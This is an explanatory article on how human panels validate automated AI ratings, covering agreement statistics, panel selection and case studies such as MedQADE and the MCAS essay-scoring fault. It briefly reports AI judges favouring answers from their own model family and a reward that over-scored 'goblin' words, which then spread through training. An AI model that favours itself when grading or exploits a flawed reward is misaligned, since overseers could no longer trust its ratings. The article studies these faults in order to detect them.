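# Human panels that check automated AI ratings: who sits on them and what they can verify

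## What an automated rating is and how a panel checks it

An automated rating is a score, grade, label or ranking that an AI system assigns to an output, a person's work or a piece of content. The system, called an automated judge, is often a large language model that follows written instructions, though school exams also rely on narrower scoring programs fitted to essays that people had already marked. The written criteria for the rating are called the rubric. A panel is a group of people, called reviewers, who check the ratings. The judgment they reach on an item is called the reference label, and the automated rating is compared with it.

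In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), for example, three language models judged chatbot answers to users who showed signs of psychosis. The rubric had seven criteria, including whether an answer validates a delusion. An automated rating here is one model's judgment on one criterion, and the reference label is the human raters' consensus.

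Exam marking has the same parts. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) uses a program to score essays in its state exam, the MCAS. The rubric, given in DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, has two criteria: development of ideas, worth up to four or five points depending on the grade, and command of standard English, worth up to three. The program's score is the automated rating, and the reference label is the score a trained human scorer gives the same essay. In content classification, a platform's automated judge might label each post as harassment or not harassment. The rubric is the platform's written policy, and the panel is the moderators who relabel some of the posts to provide the reference labels.

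A reference label can itself be wrong. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. Both are competent, but the rubric has no rule on whether an omission counts. Tallam adds that five people who share a misunderstanding will agree very consistently, so agreement among reviewers doesn't prove they are right.

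### Why errors in ratings spread

An automated judge repeats an error on every item of the kind it gets wrong, so the error can affect more people than a chatbot's single wrong answer to one user. The wrong ratings can then affect which posts are removed, what grades students receive, and which version of a model a company releases.

In training the effect goes further, because the ratings change the model. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward designed to give ChatGPT a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, that reward scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same problem without those words. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions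 of "goblin". The habit also appeared in answers outside that personality, and creature words got into the example texts on which OpenAI trained a later model, GPT-5.5. Reviewers reading the outputs one at a time would have had little reason to object, because a single mention of a goblin is harmless and the fault became visible only in the totals.

### The steps of a check

Suppose a judge has marked 100,000 chatbot answers acceptable or unacceptable. It passed 95,000 (95%) and failed 5,000. The company that runs the chatbot has a panel with time to read 400 answers.

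The judge first rates every answer. Someone then selects the 400 for review, either at random or by a rule that picks out doubtful cases. Reviewers rate the 400 under the same rubric, preferably in blind review, meaning they record their own verdicts before they see the judge's. The company then compares the two sets of verdicts and counts the matches. Finally, it can either leave the judge alone and correct the estimate of how many answers are acceptable, or change the judge's instructions and have it rate the answers again.

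*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) reports a small check of this kind. The experiment tested whether language models warn users that a correlation does not establish a cause. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 480 answers from 0 to 3. Okumura, an econometrician, then scored 50 of them without seeing Claude's scores. The two scores matched on 90% of these answers and never differed by more than a point. Okumura kept the automated scores.

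That is decent evidence about those 50 answers. But all 50 came from a group of 60 that one model wrote under one of the two prompt conditions, so no human checked the scores of the 420 answers outside that group. That model, Claude Opus 4.7, was also the grader, so it had rated its own answers throughout the sample. Okumura acknowledges that the check does not validate the scores for the other models and conditions.

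### Random and systematic error

A judge with random error is sometimes a point too harsh and sometimes a point too lenient, so it gets individual items wrong, but over 100,000 items the mistakes largely cancel out. Systematic error recurs in the same direction for one kind of case, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove it.

Running the judge twice reveals only random error. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* shows that a judge can have little random error and still have a systematic one. The project compared three AI systems with human markers on undergraduate psychology essays. The University of Cambridge reports that there were 761 essays, from three British universities. When the researchers had 100 essays marked again over five days, two of the systems gave the identical mark 98% and 99% of the time, and the third did so 84% of the time. Random error was therefore small, but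 every system pulled marks towards the middle. On average, an essay that a human had marked 75 came out several points lower, and one marked 50 came out several points higher. Averaging the three systems did not help, because all three had the same bias.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same combination in judges that choose the better of two answers. They showed the judges each pair in both orders, so a judge unaffected by position would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly (a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect) but favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons.

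Some systematic errors run in only one direction. Developers often put a few worked examples in a judge's instructions, and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of "yes" verdicts in those examples while keeping the answers being judged fixed. Examples tilted towards acceptance raised measured accuracy on one question-answering benchmark by 26.8 points, while an equal tilt towards rejection left the judge close to the human consensus. A developer who saw only the inflated score would think the model was better than it is. Finding such an error requires a standard from outside the judge, which the panel is meant to supply.

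### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

A judge that sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable can go wrong in two ways, and a single accuracy figure mixes them. Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable items that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of truly unacceptable items that it fails. Suppose the panel reads a random 400 of the 100,000 answers, takes its own verdicts as the truth, and gets these counts:

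| | Panel: acceptable | Panel: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: passed | 364 | 16 | 380 |
| Judge: failed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

Judge and panel agree on 368 answers, or 92%. Sensitivity is 364 out of 380, about 96%. Specificity is 4 out of 20, which is 20%: the judge let through four of every five bad answers. (Twenty bad answers are few to rest a percentage on.)

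Language models can be this lopsided as judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had them check feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern the paper calls agreeableness bias. When bad items are rare, this bias barely lowers overall accuracy. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a group of language models looked for faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs. The group flagged 1.7% of the pairs, although 5.5% were faulty. Most of its verdicts were right because most pairs were sound, even though it missed most of the faulty ones.

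In the example of the 400 answers, the judge's 95% pass rate happens to equal the panel's, because the 16 errors in one direction cancel the 16 in the other. This is luck, and it does not last. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true share of acceptable answers, θ, and the pass rate one should expect from the judge:

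$$\text{expected pass rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

If the chatbot gets worse, so that only 80% of its answers are acceptable, and the judge doesn't change, the expected pass rate is 0.958 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20, or about 92.6%. The share of acceptable answers has fallen by 15 percentage points, but the automated score has fallen by less than 2.5.

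Kappa is a way to ask how much of the agreement between two raters goes beyond what chance would produce. With p<sub>o</sub> for the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the judge and panel had each passed 95% of the answers at random, both would pass the same answer 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both would fail it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so chance agreement is 90.5%. They actually agreed on 92%, which gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Out of 400 answers, they matched on 368, compared with 362 expected by chance. A judge that passed every answer unread would agree with this panel 95% of the time, more than the real judge's 92%, but its kappa would be zero.

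The same percentage agreement can mean something different when the labels are balanced. Norman and colleagues tested their judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer was equally likely to come first or second, so chance agreement was near 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human labels on 95.6% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.90. They also report a gap of 34 to 41 points between agreement and kappa on another benchmark, MT-Bench, but this result should be read with caution. If chance agreement is about one third, as they estimate, 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Much of the difference is probably because their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie.

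Researchers disagree about using kappa when one label dominates. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* uses it on the grounds that it handles imbalance well, and reports values from 0.56 to 0.75 for its three judges. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because, with skewed labels, kappa can fall sharply while raw agreement stays high. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both kappa and raw agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which concerns the extraction of legal reasoning, shows the problem. On one of its rating scales, the ratings matched exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11. Nearly all the ratings were in one category, so a few small mismatches were enough to push kappa below zero.

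A low kappa can thus reflect a bad judge or a lopsided set of cases. In the example of the 400 answers, it reflects both. The four counts in the table show that only 20 answers were bad and that the judge passed 16 of them, which kappa alone would not reveal.

### Three occasions for checking

The judge is validated before anyone relies on it. In Massachusetts, trained scorers mark thousands of essays, the scoring program learns from the marked essays, and the department then tests the program on further essays that people have scored. For language-model judges, Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol of reporting kappa as the main figure, swapping the order of the answers, repeating the run at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks of different kinds.

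Benchmarks alone are weak evidence, though, because AI systems can agree with human markers much more often at one institution than at another. In the OpRaise study, a combination of the same three AI systems chose the same degree class as the human markers for 63% of essays at Cambridge but only 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. OpRaise therefore advises each institution to validate the systems on its own scripts.

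A continuing audit checks ratings while the judge is in use. It is necessary because the cases change and the judge may change too. Norman and colleagues note that providers update hosted models, sometimes without notice. Massachusetts has human scorers give a second score to 10% of the essays in grades 3 to 8 and to every essay in grade 10.

An appeal starts with someone the rating affects, or someone acting for them. In July 2025 a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' essays did not fit their scores. Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) that a district official re-scored one of them from zero to six out of seven. The testing contractor investigated and found a technical fault that had affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays. If the 10% audit sample was random, human scorers would have marked about 140 of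 the affected essays. The department nevertheless says it learned of the fault during the period for schools to report discrepancies.

Appeals can also be numerous. Texas received 64,489 requests to rescore reading exams in spring 2026 and raised more than 13,300 scores, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). But appeals are a skewed sample of a judge's errors, because a pupil whose essay got six points and deserved two has no reason to complain.

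## Expert panels: selection, size and disagreement

In validation, audits and appeals, a person makes the final decision on whether a rating is right. Almost anyone can check whether a chatbot replied in the user's language, but checking whether it gave the right dose of a drug requires medical knowledge, so developers and researchers recruit experts for that kind of work.

### What makes a reviewer an expert

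Subject knowledge is the first thing to look for in a reviewer. A reviewer without it can still judge whether an answer is clear and polite, but has to guess whether it is true. Developers don't always require it. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had stopped letting contractors who rated answers from its chatbot Gemini skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as in coding or mathematics. They were told instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the gap. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly change its algorithms but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. That reply is fair for style, but an accuracy rating from someone who can't follow the answer is close to noise, and the note helps only if somebody later separates those ratings from the rest.

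Experts also need training on the rubric, because they can know the subject without knowing which answers the rubric accepts. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had physicians mark short answers to medical exam questions. The marking guidelines include the question of which blood group is the universal donor. "O negative" is correct, but "O" alone is incorrect because it is too vague. Without this example, a good doctor could reasonably have accepted "O".

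The third qualification is independence from the developer. Employees often know a system best, but they have a stake in how it scores. Outsiders have less of a stake but depend on the developer for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this dependence. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. Anthropic let METR see internal evidence but kept the right to redact anything non-public. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they rested on redacted material. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers can't retrace how METR reached its judgment.

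### Three panels of clinicians

For HealthBench (2025), a test of how well chatbots answer health questions, OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries and 26 specialties. Most of their work was writing a rubric of 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, such as a fact a good answer must mention or advice it must avoid. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against these criteria. OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts on whether answers met a smaller set of shared criteria, and GPT-4.1 agreed with those verdicts about as well as individual physicians did.

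More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors supported the work in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Clinicians rated over 1,800 answers to users in serious mental-health situations, and their agreement on which answers were desirable ranged from 71% to 77%.

How good 74% agreement is depends on how often the clinicians call answers undesirable. It corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48 if each clinician calls half the answers undesirable, but only about 0.19 if each calls a fifth undesirable. In both projects, OpenAI chose the experts who judged its products or wrote the test for them.

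Philipp and colleagues' panel had no such tie to a developer. Their benchmark, MedQADE, consists of 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Five language models answered every question, and ten physicians marked the resulting 19,000 answers correct or incorrect. Physicians could also abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge. They had the flashcard's answer for guidance and worked alone, with no discussion or joint calibration session.

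All ten panel members were co-authors of the study, so they had some interest in the benchmark turning out well, though not in any particular model scoring well. Their narrow range of specialties matters more. The questions cover what any German doctor must know to qualify, but eight of the ten physicians whom Philipp and colleagues credit with the investigation belong to neurology departments. One of the other two is a paediatrician. The paper acknowledges that the panel does not represent every specialty.

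Ten physicians could not each mark 19,000 answers, so the study divided the work. All ten marked the answers to a random core of 200 questions, which let the study measure how well they agreed. Two physicians marked the answers to each of the other 3,600 questions, and the tenth physician added a mark when those two did not produce a majority. This took about 53,000 individual marks, compared with 190,000 if all ten had marked every answer.

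### How often experts agree

On the 200 shared questions, pairs of MedQADE physicians gave the same verdict on an answer 84% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.61. They disagreed on the rest even though the answers were short, usually a single medical term, and a model solution was on the screen.

The physicians agreed far less about how hard the questions were than about correctness. Each physician rated every question easy, medium or hard. Philipp and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but handles many raters. It was 0.21 for difficulty, compared with about 0.60 for correctness. The guidelines define a correct answer in some detail but leave difficulty to the physician's own feeling, which probably explains much of the gap.

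Agreement falls further when the questions are looser. *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) compared a GPT-4 judge with medical experts. Both picked the better of two summaries of a medical text on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, without seeing which model had written which summary. The experts saw the summaries in random order. Average agreement was 19.2% among all the experts and 54% in groups of three.

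These figures may be less bad than they look. If they count only unanimous verdicts, the percentage falls as the group grows, whatever the quality of its members, because a single dissenter breaks the agreement. Three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time on a two-way choice will be unanimous in 52% of cases. Seven such reviewers will be unanimous in only 21%, although their majority will be right about 97% of the time. A large group can therefore have low unanimity and still have a reliable majority. Low unanimity can also occur because experts have different tastes in summaries, in which case there is no correct verdict.

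In the study, GPT-4 as judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time. This is an easier test than matching the majority, and it gets easier the more the experts disagree, because a divided group covers more of the possible verdicts. If the judge and the experts all picked at random among "first is better", "second is better" and "tie", the judge would match at least one expert 70% of the time with three experts and 87% with five.

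### What human disagreement does to a judge's score

How often a judge and a reviewer agree depends on the errors of both. If a reviewer is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, a perfect judge will agree with the reviewer 80% of the time, because each of the reviewer's mistakes counts as a disagreement. A judge that is also right 80% of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. A judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the reviewer will agree on 100%, a higher rate than the perfect judge's.

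When experts agree with each other 75% of the time, we shouldn't expect an automated judge to agree with one of them 95% of the time, and we should be suspicious if it does. Studies therefore compare judge–human agreement with human–human agreement instead of with 100%.

A judge's agreement with a panel's consensus isn't directly comparable to the agreement between two panel members, because a consensus contains fewer stray errors than one person's verdicts and is therefore easier to agree with. In MedQADE, the best automated judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 against the consensus of the ten physicians, while pairs of physicians averaged only 0.61. MedQADE therefore also compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine. The physicians averaged 0.71 on this measure, slightly above Gemini, but the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.67 to 0.75 for the physicians,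 0.62 to 0.75 for Gemini), so the data don't show which is better. The other eight automated judges scored between 0.33 and 0.62.

Even a fair comparison of this kind leaves out the cases in which a reviewer declined to judge. MedQADE's agreement figures exclude every abstention, and the physicians and the models used that option very differently:

| | Abstention on the easiest questions | Abstention on the hardest questions |
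|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.5% |

The two AI judges that agreed most closely with the physicians never abstained in 19,000 ratings. The physicians abstained about five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. They also varied widely on the hardest questions, where the upper quartile of their abstention rates was 41%. A hospital that looked only at the kappas would think Gemini 3 Flash could stand in for one of these doctors, and would miss that the doctor sometimes passes a case to a colleague while the model, on this evidence, never does. When such a judge is wrong, nothing in its rating shows that someone should check it.

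It is less clear how much this counts against the models. The rubric told raters to abstain when they lacked the expertise, and a neurologist may lack expertise in obstetrics that a language model has. The study also did not test whether the judges were wrong more often on the questions where physicians abstained. The two judges that abstained most, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, also agreed least with the physicians, so frequent abstention is not a sign of quality. A useful judge would abstain on the cases it is likely to get wrong, and the abstention rate alone can't show whether it does.

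Good average agreement can also hide favouritism. Five of the nine judges had written answers in the benchmark. Four of those five passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families passed the same answers. Gaps of that size could change the ranking of models with close scores. Philipp and colleagues recommend using judges from a different family than the models being tested, and checking the judges against a set of answers that physicians have marked.

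### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Automated ratings can also cover an organisation's work, which its own staff know best. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measurements including one of how much AI research and development AI systems perform themselves. Anthropic used its own models to rate areas of its research on a scale of automation levels. The headline result was that Claude "leads" 26% of the work.

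For the human check, staff rated the areas they worked in, without seeing the evidence the model had used. In the reported results, the model matched staff exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time, while pairs of staff matched each other exactly 35% of the time.

These reviewers knew the subject as well as anyone could, but they were not independent of the developer. They were also describing their own jobs, which people may have reasons to present as more or less automated than they are. Rating without the model's evidence kept them from simply following its rating, as in blind review, but it also meant that they and the model worked from different information. A mismatch could mean that the model misapplied the scale or that it lacked information every member of the team had.

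The model agreed with staff more often than staff agreed with each other, but so would any rater that tends towards the middle. Suppose three colleagues place the same area at levels 2, 3 and 4, and the model places it at 3. The model matches one colleague out of three, and no two colleagues match. Exact agreement can't show whether the model's rating fits the evidence better than theirs or is just the safest level. People who do the work chose the same level only 35% of the time, which suggests that the boundaries between levels are unclear and that the headline share of 26% is therefore imprecise too.

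The 97% figure is weaker than it looks. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that over 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, including the 26% that Claude leads. "Collaborates" and "leads" are neighbouring levels, so roughly 64% of the work was at "collaborates". If staff ratings were distributed like the published ones, a judge that answered "collaborates" every time without reading anything would match them exactly about 64% of the time, more often than the real model did. It would also come within one level of the staff rating more than 90% of the time, even before counting work that staff placed one level below "collaborates".

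Two people who rated at random in those proportions would choose the same level nearly half the time (0.64² + 0.26² is already 0.48), but actual pairs of staff matched only 35% of the time. So staff probably spread their ratings over more levels than the published distribution suggests, or the check covered a different mix of work. If the ratings were more spread out, the unthinking judge would do worse and the 97% would be stronger evidence for the model. Settling this would take a table of the model's level against the staff's level for every area, along with the share of staff pairs that came within one level of each other. The most important cells for the headline number would be those on the border between "collaborates" and "leads", because a one-level error there changes the 26% but still counts as a success in the 97%.

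Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams, and have them monitor measurements such as these. This would address the question of independence, but the evaluators would know less about each area than the staff do, so they would probably still have to interview the people whose work they were rating.

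### Majority vote and adjudication

When reviewers disagree, their verdicts have to be combined into one reference label. The simplest rule is majority vote, which uses the label that more than half of them chose. An odd number of reviewers prevents ties on a yes-or-no question, provided that nobody abstains. In adjudication, another reviewer judges the case, or the original reviewers discuss it until they settle it. Adding an adjudicator takes less reviewer time than using a large panel, since the extra person reads only disputed items. The adjudicator's decision is final in some schemes and counts as one more vote in others.

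MedQADE used the second arrangement. In the part of the benchmark where two physicians marked each answer, 2,770 of 18,000 answers (15%) had no majority at first. The tenth physician's marks resolved 2,537 of these but created 120 new ties. The consensus was the majority verdict among physicians who did not abstain, so when one of the two abstained, the other's verdict became the consensus. The tenth physician marked all five answers to a question if even one was in dispute, and could therefore contradict such a lone verdict and create a one-to-one tie. MedQADE excluded the 374 of 19,000 answers (2%) that still had no reference label. Excluding a small number of answers is normal, but these were the ones experts found hardest to settle, so any judge scored on the rest has a slightly easier task.

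"Consensus" can refer to ten physicians who agree, two who agree, or, as with the lone verdicts, one whose colleague abstained. A benchmark that stores only the final label does not record which of these it was. MedQADE's records keep the individual marks, so later users can see how much support each label had.

### How many reviewers are enough

Majority voting works because people who err independently rarely make the same mistake on the same item. Let each of *n* reviewers be right with probability *p*, with *n* odd. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half are right:

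$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five reviewers are each independently right 80% of the time, exactly three are right in 20.5% of cases, exactly four in 41.0%, and all five in 32.8%. The majority is therefore right in 94.2% of cases and wrong in about one in seventeen.

The weak point is the assumption that reviewers err independently. Suppose that all five are wrong in the same 10% of cases, perhaps because they trained under the same outdated guideline or because the rubric is misleading. If each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, each must be right in 0.80 / 0.90 = 88.9% of the remaining cases. A majority of five such reviewers is right in 98.8% of those cases, so the panel is right in 0.90 × 0.988 = 89.0% of all cases. Adding reviewers can push the 98.8% towards 100%, but the panel's overall accuracy can never exceed 90%.

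| Reviewers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misunderstanding in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

Expanding a panel from five reviewers to nine cuts its errors by about two thirds if the reviewers make mistakes independently. If they share a misunderstanding, the four extra reviewers raise accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the money would be better spent on a reviewer from a different background or a clearer rubric.

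This is hard to notice because the worse panel agrees more often. Two independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time give the same verdict in 68% of cases. Two reviewers with the shared misunderstanding agree in all of the affected 10% of cases and in about 80% of the rest, or 82% overall. Anyone who chose the panel with higher agreement would pick the one that is wrong nearly twice as often. If only disagreements go to an adjudicator, adjudication won't catch the shared errors, because the panel is unanimous on them. An organisation can find some of these errors by sending a random share of unanimous cases to an outside expert, ideally one who trained elsewhere.

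No one can determine the size of the shared part from the reviewers' verdicts alone. The 10% here is only an illustration, but real panels do have a shared part. If eight out of ten members work in neurology departments, for example, they may well have the same gaps in dermatology.

The same reasoning applies to panels of AI judges. Philipp and colleagues searched combinations of their seven better judges for the majority vote that best matched the physicians. The best group, chosen and scored on the same 200 questions, had five judges and a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Adding four judges to the best one therefore gained almost nothing. This is partly because the other four were weaker, but the vote would probably have helped more if their errors had been independent of Gemini's.

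The formula also assumes that every case is equally hard, but some cases mislead most reviewers. If only 45% of qualified people get a particular case right, the majority of a five-person panel gets it right 41% of the time, and larger panels do worse. Adding reviewers makes the panel more likely to reproduce the prevailing opinion, which helps only when that opinion is correct.

### AI validators against one, three and five people

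A cheaper option is to have AI systems do the checking. The November 2026 study *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* measured how many human judges an AI checker can replace when checking grammar tests. Its AI panel overlooked most of the faulty items. Each item is a pair of sentences, one of which the benchmark labels acceptable. The human judges, who are the experts here, are speakers of the language. A pair counted as faulty if no more than half of them chose the sentence labeled acceptable.

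The English benchmark, BLiMP, has 348 sentence pairs with verdicts from about 20 crowd workers each, and 19 of the pairs were faulty. The researchers shuffled the workers for every pair 1,000 times, each time treating the first one, three or five as a panel and the rest as the reference. They compared three language models with the same reference. In the forced-choice version, each model picked the more natural sentence in each pair, as the workers had done. In the rating version, it scored each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and the checker flagged a pair if the supposedly acceptable sentence did not score higher.

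| Checker (English pairs) | Faulty pairs it found | Share of its flags that were correct | Agreement with the remaining workers' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 47% | 16% | 86.9% |
| 3 people | 46% | 26% | 91.9% |
| 5 people | 44% | 32% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, forced choice | 9% | 36% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, forced choice | 20% | 26% | 94.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, forced choice | 17% | 21% | 93.7% |
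| Majority of the three models | 11% | 29% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating | 39% | 19% | 90.1% |

Every forced-choice model scores higher than five people on agreement but finds far fewer faulty pairs than a single person does. So few pairs are faulty that approving all 348 labels unread would have been right 94.5% of the time.

In the human rows, going from one person to five did not raise the share of faulty pairs found, but it doubled the share of flags that were correct, from 16% to 32%. Larger panels raised fewer false alarms because one person's unusual verdict no longer decided the result. They probably found no more faults because many faulty pairs divide people almost evenly, and a panel of five is no more decisive than one person when opinion is evenly split.

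The study combined both kinds of performance in the F1 score, an average that is high only when a checker finds many of the faults and raises few false alarms. One person scored 0.24, three people 0.33 and five people 0.37. The best AI checker, Gemini in the rating version, scored 0.25, about the same as one person. This ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers' preregistered plan required the best AI checker to score clearly below the panel of three, but with only 19 faulty pairs, the interval for the difference ran from −0.30 to +0.15. They call the result a weak pass. The ranking was similar on a larger French benchmark with 1,693 pairs and 112 faults, where the best AI checker scored 0.37, above one person (0.30) and below three (0.41).

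The stronger finding is that the good pairs the AI checkers wrongly flagged were also harder for other language models. Ten other models took the same grammar tests. On pairs that people considered sound, these models scored 18.9 percentage points lower when Gemini had flagged the pair than when it had not. The gap was in the same direction for all 70 combinations of test-taking model and AI checker, and a replication in Dutch, with the method fixed beforehand, found a gap of 13.4 points. Pairs that a single person flagged were also harder for the models, but by less.

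The AI checker and the models under test share this error, so a benchmark's maintainers who delete whatever the checker flags will delete many sound questions that the models get wrong. In the French test, the filter removed 426 pairs, of which only 85 were faulty, and kept 27 faulty ones. Across the English and French tests, the filter raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random did not change them. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so someone who only wanted to know which was best would have noticed no problem. But the scores would have overstated how much grammar all ten knew.

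## Community panels: lay reviewers and people affected

The crowd workers who checked the grammar tests counted as experts only because they spoke the language. Many panels rely on similar knowledge, which people gain by living somewhere or belonging to a group. Their members are lay reviewers, who have no professional training in the subject, and are often people the rated system will affect, such as patients who will use a health chatbot.

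Such reviewers may notice that a rubric measures the wrong thing. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) interviewed Indian health organisations about what makes a chatbot's answer good. The organisations said an answer should start by asking for details that people often leave out of their first question. A chatbot that did this would lose marks under a rubric that rewards only complete answers.

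People who know a place also notice when an answer misrepresents it. Hamna and colleagues cite research by Hall and colleagues in which raters from outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotypical depictions of it as representative.

Affected people are also well placed to notice errors that mostly affect one group. Suppose an automated judge wrongly removes 30% of posts in a dialect that makes up 5% of the traffic, and 0.5% of all other posts. Its overall error rate is about 2%, which may look fine to the platform, but speakers of the dialect would see their ordinary jokes being removed.

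Lay reviewers usually can't check technical correctness. Hamna and colleagues' reviewers were confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness but found accuracy hard to judge, even though the rubric asked only whether the information seemed right based on general knowledge. Their accuracy ratings measure how plausible an answer sounds, so an answer that gives the wrong dose in fluent Malayalam might well pass.

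### Choosing the members

Random selection gives everyone in a population a known chance of a seat, and organisers can add quotas so that the panel matches the census on traits such as age and gender. This keeps organisers from picking people they expect to agree with them, but a small random panel often misses small groups. If a group is 5% of the population, each member has a 95% chance of coming from outside it. The chance that all 12 members of a panel do is

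$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

The panel therefore has no members from the group about 54% of the time, exactly one 34% of the time, and two or more only 12% of the time. It would need 59 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one person from the group.

A group that makes up 5% of the population is due 0.6 of a seat on a 12-person panel, so a quota gives it either no seat or more than its share. One person also can't show how much opinion varies within the group. Quotas on several traits at once use up seats quickly, because two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations.

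Recruiting through affected groups avoids the problem by going straight to the people concerned. But the recruiting organisation influences who represents the group, and people it doesn't reach are left out. Community organisations also have little time to spare. Those that Hamna and colleagues interviewed could manage a few sessions of about an hour but not detailed rating work.

Paid crowdwork is quick, and the organiser can screen workers for language or country. But Hamna and colleagues point out that platform companies usually set the terms and decide which submissions are acceptable, which often leaves workers little room for feedback. A worker who thinks the rubric is wrong may have no way to report it. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that crowd workers may also answer partly according to what they think the study expects.

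Open volunteering accepts anyone who meets some basic conditions. It can produce millions of ratings at little cost, but the most active volunteers dominate. On Community Notes, where volunteers attach corrections to posts on the social network X, the top 10% of contributors wrote 58% of the notes, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025). Volunteers can also organise to influence ratings. Columbia Journalism Review found a Telegram channel that asked its subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's own X posts as unhelpful.

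### How much ratings depend on the rater

*DICES Dataset* (2023) was an early attempt to measure how much judgments of chatbot safety differ between groups. One part contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. According to *SimBench* (2025), 173 raters from the United States and India judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe, with an average of 72 responses per question. The usual two or three ratings per item would be too few to distinguish differences between countries from differences between individuals.

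Even with 72 ratings of a single conversation, 36 from each country, and opinion about evenly split, the gap between the countries has to exceed roughly 23 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Researchers can detect smaller differences only across many conversations.

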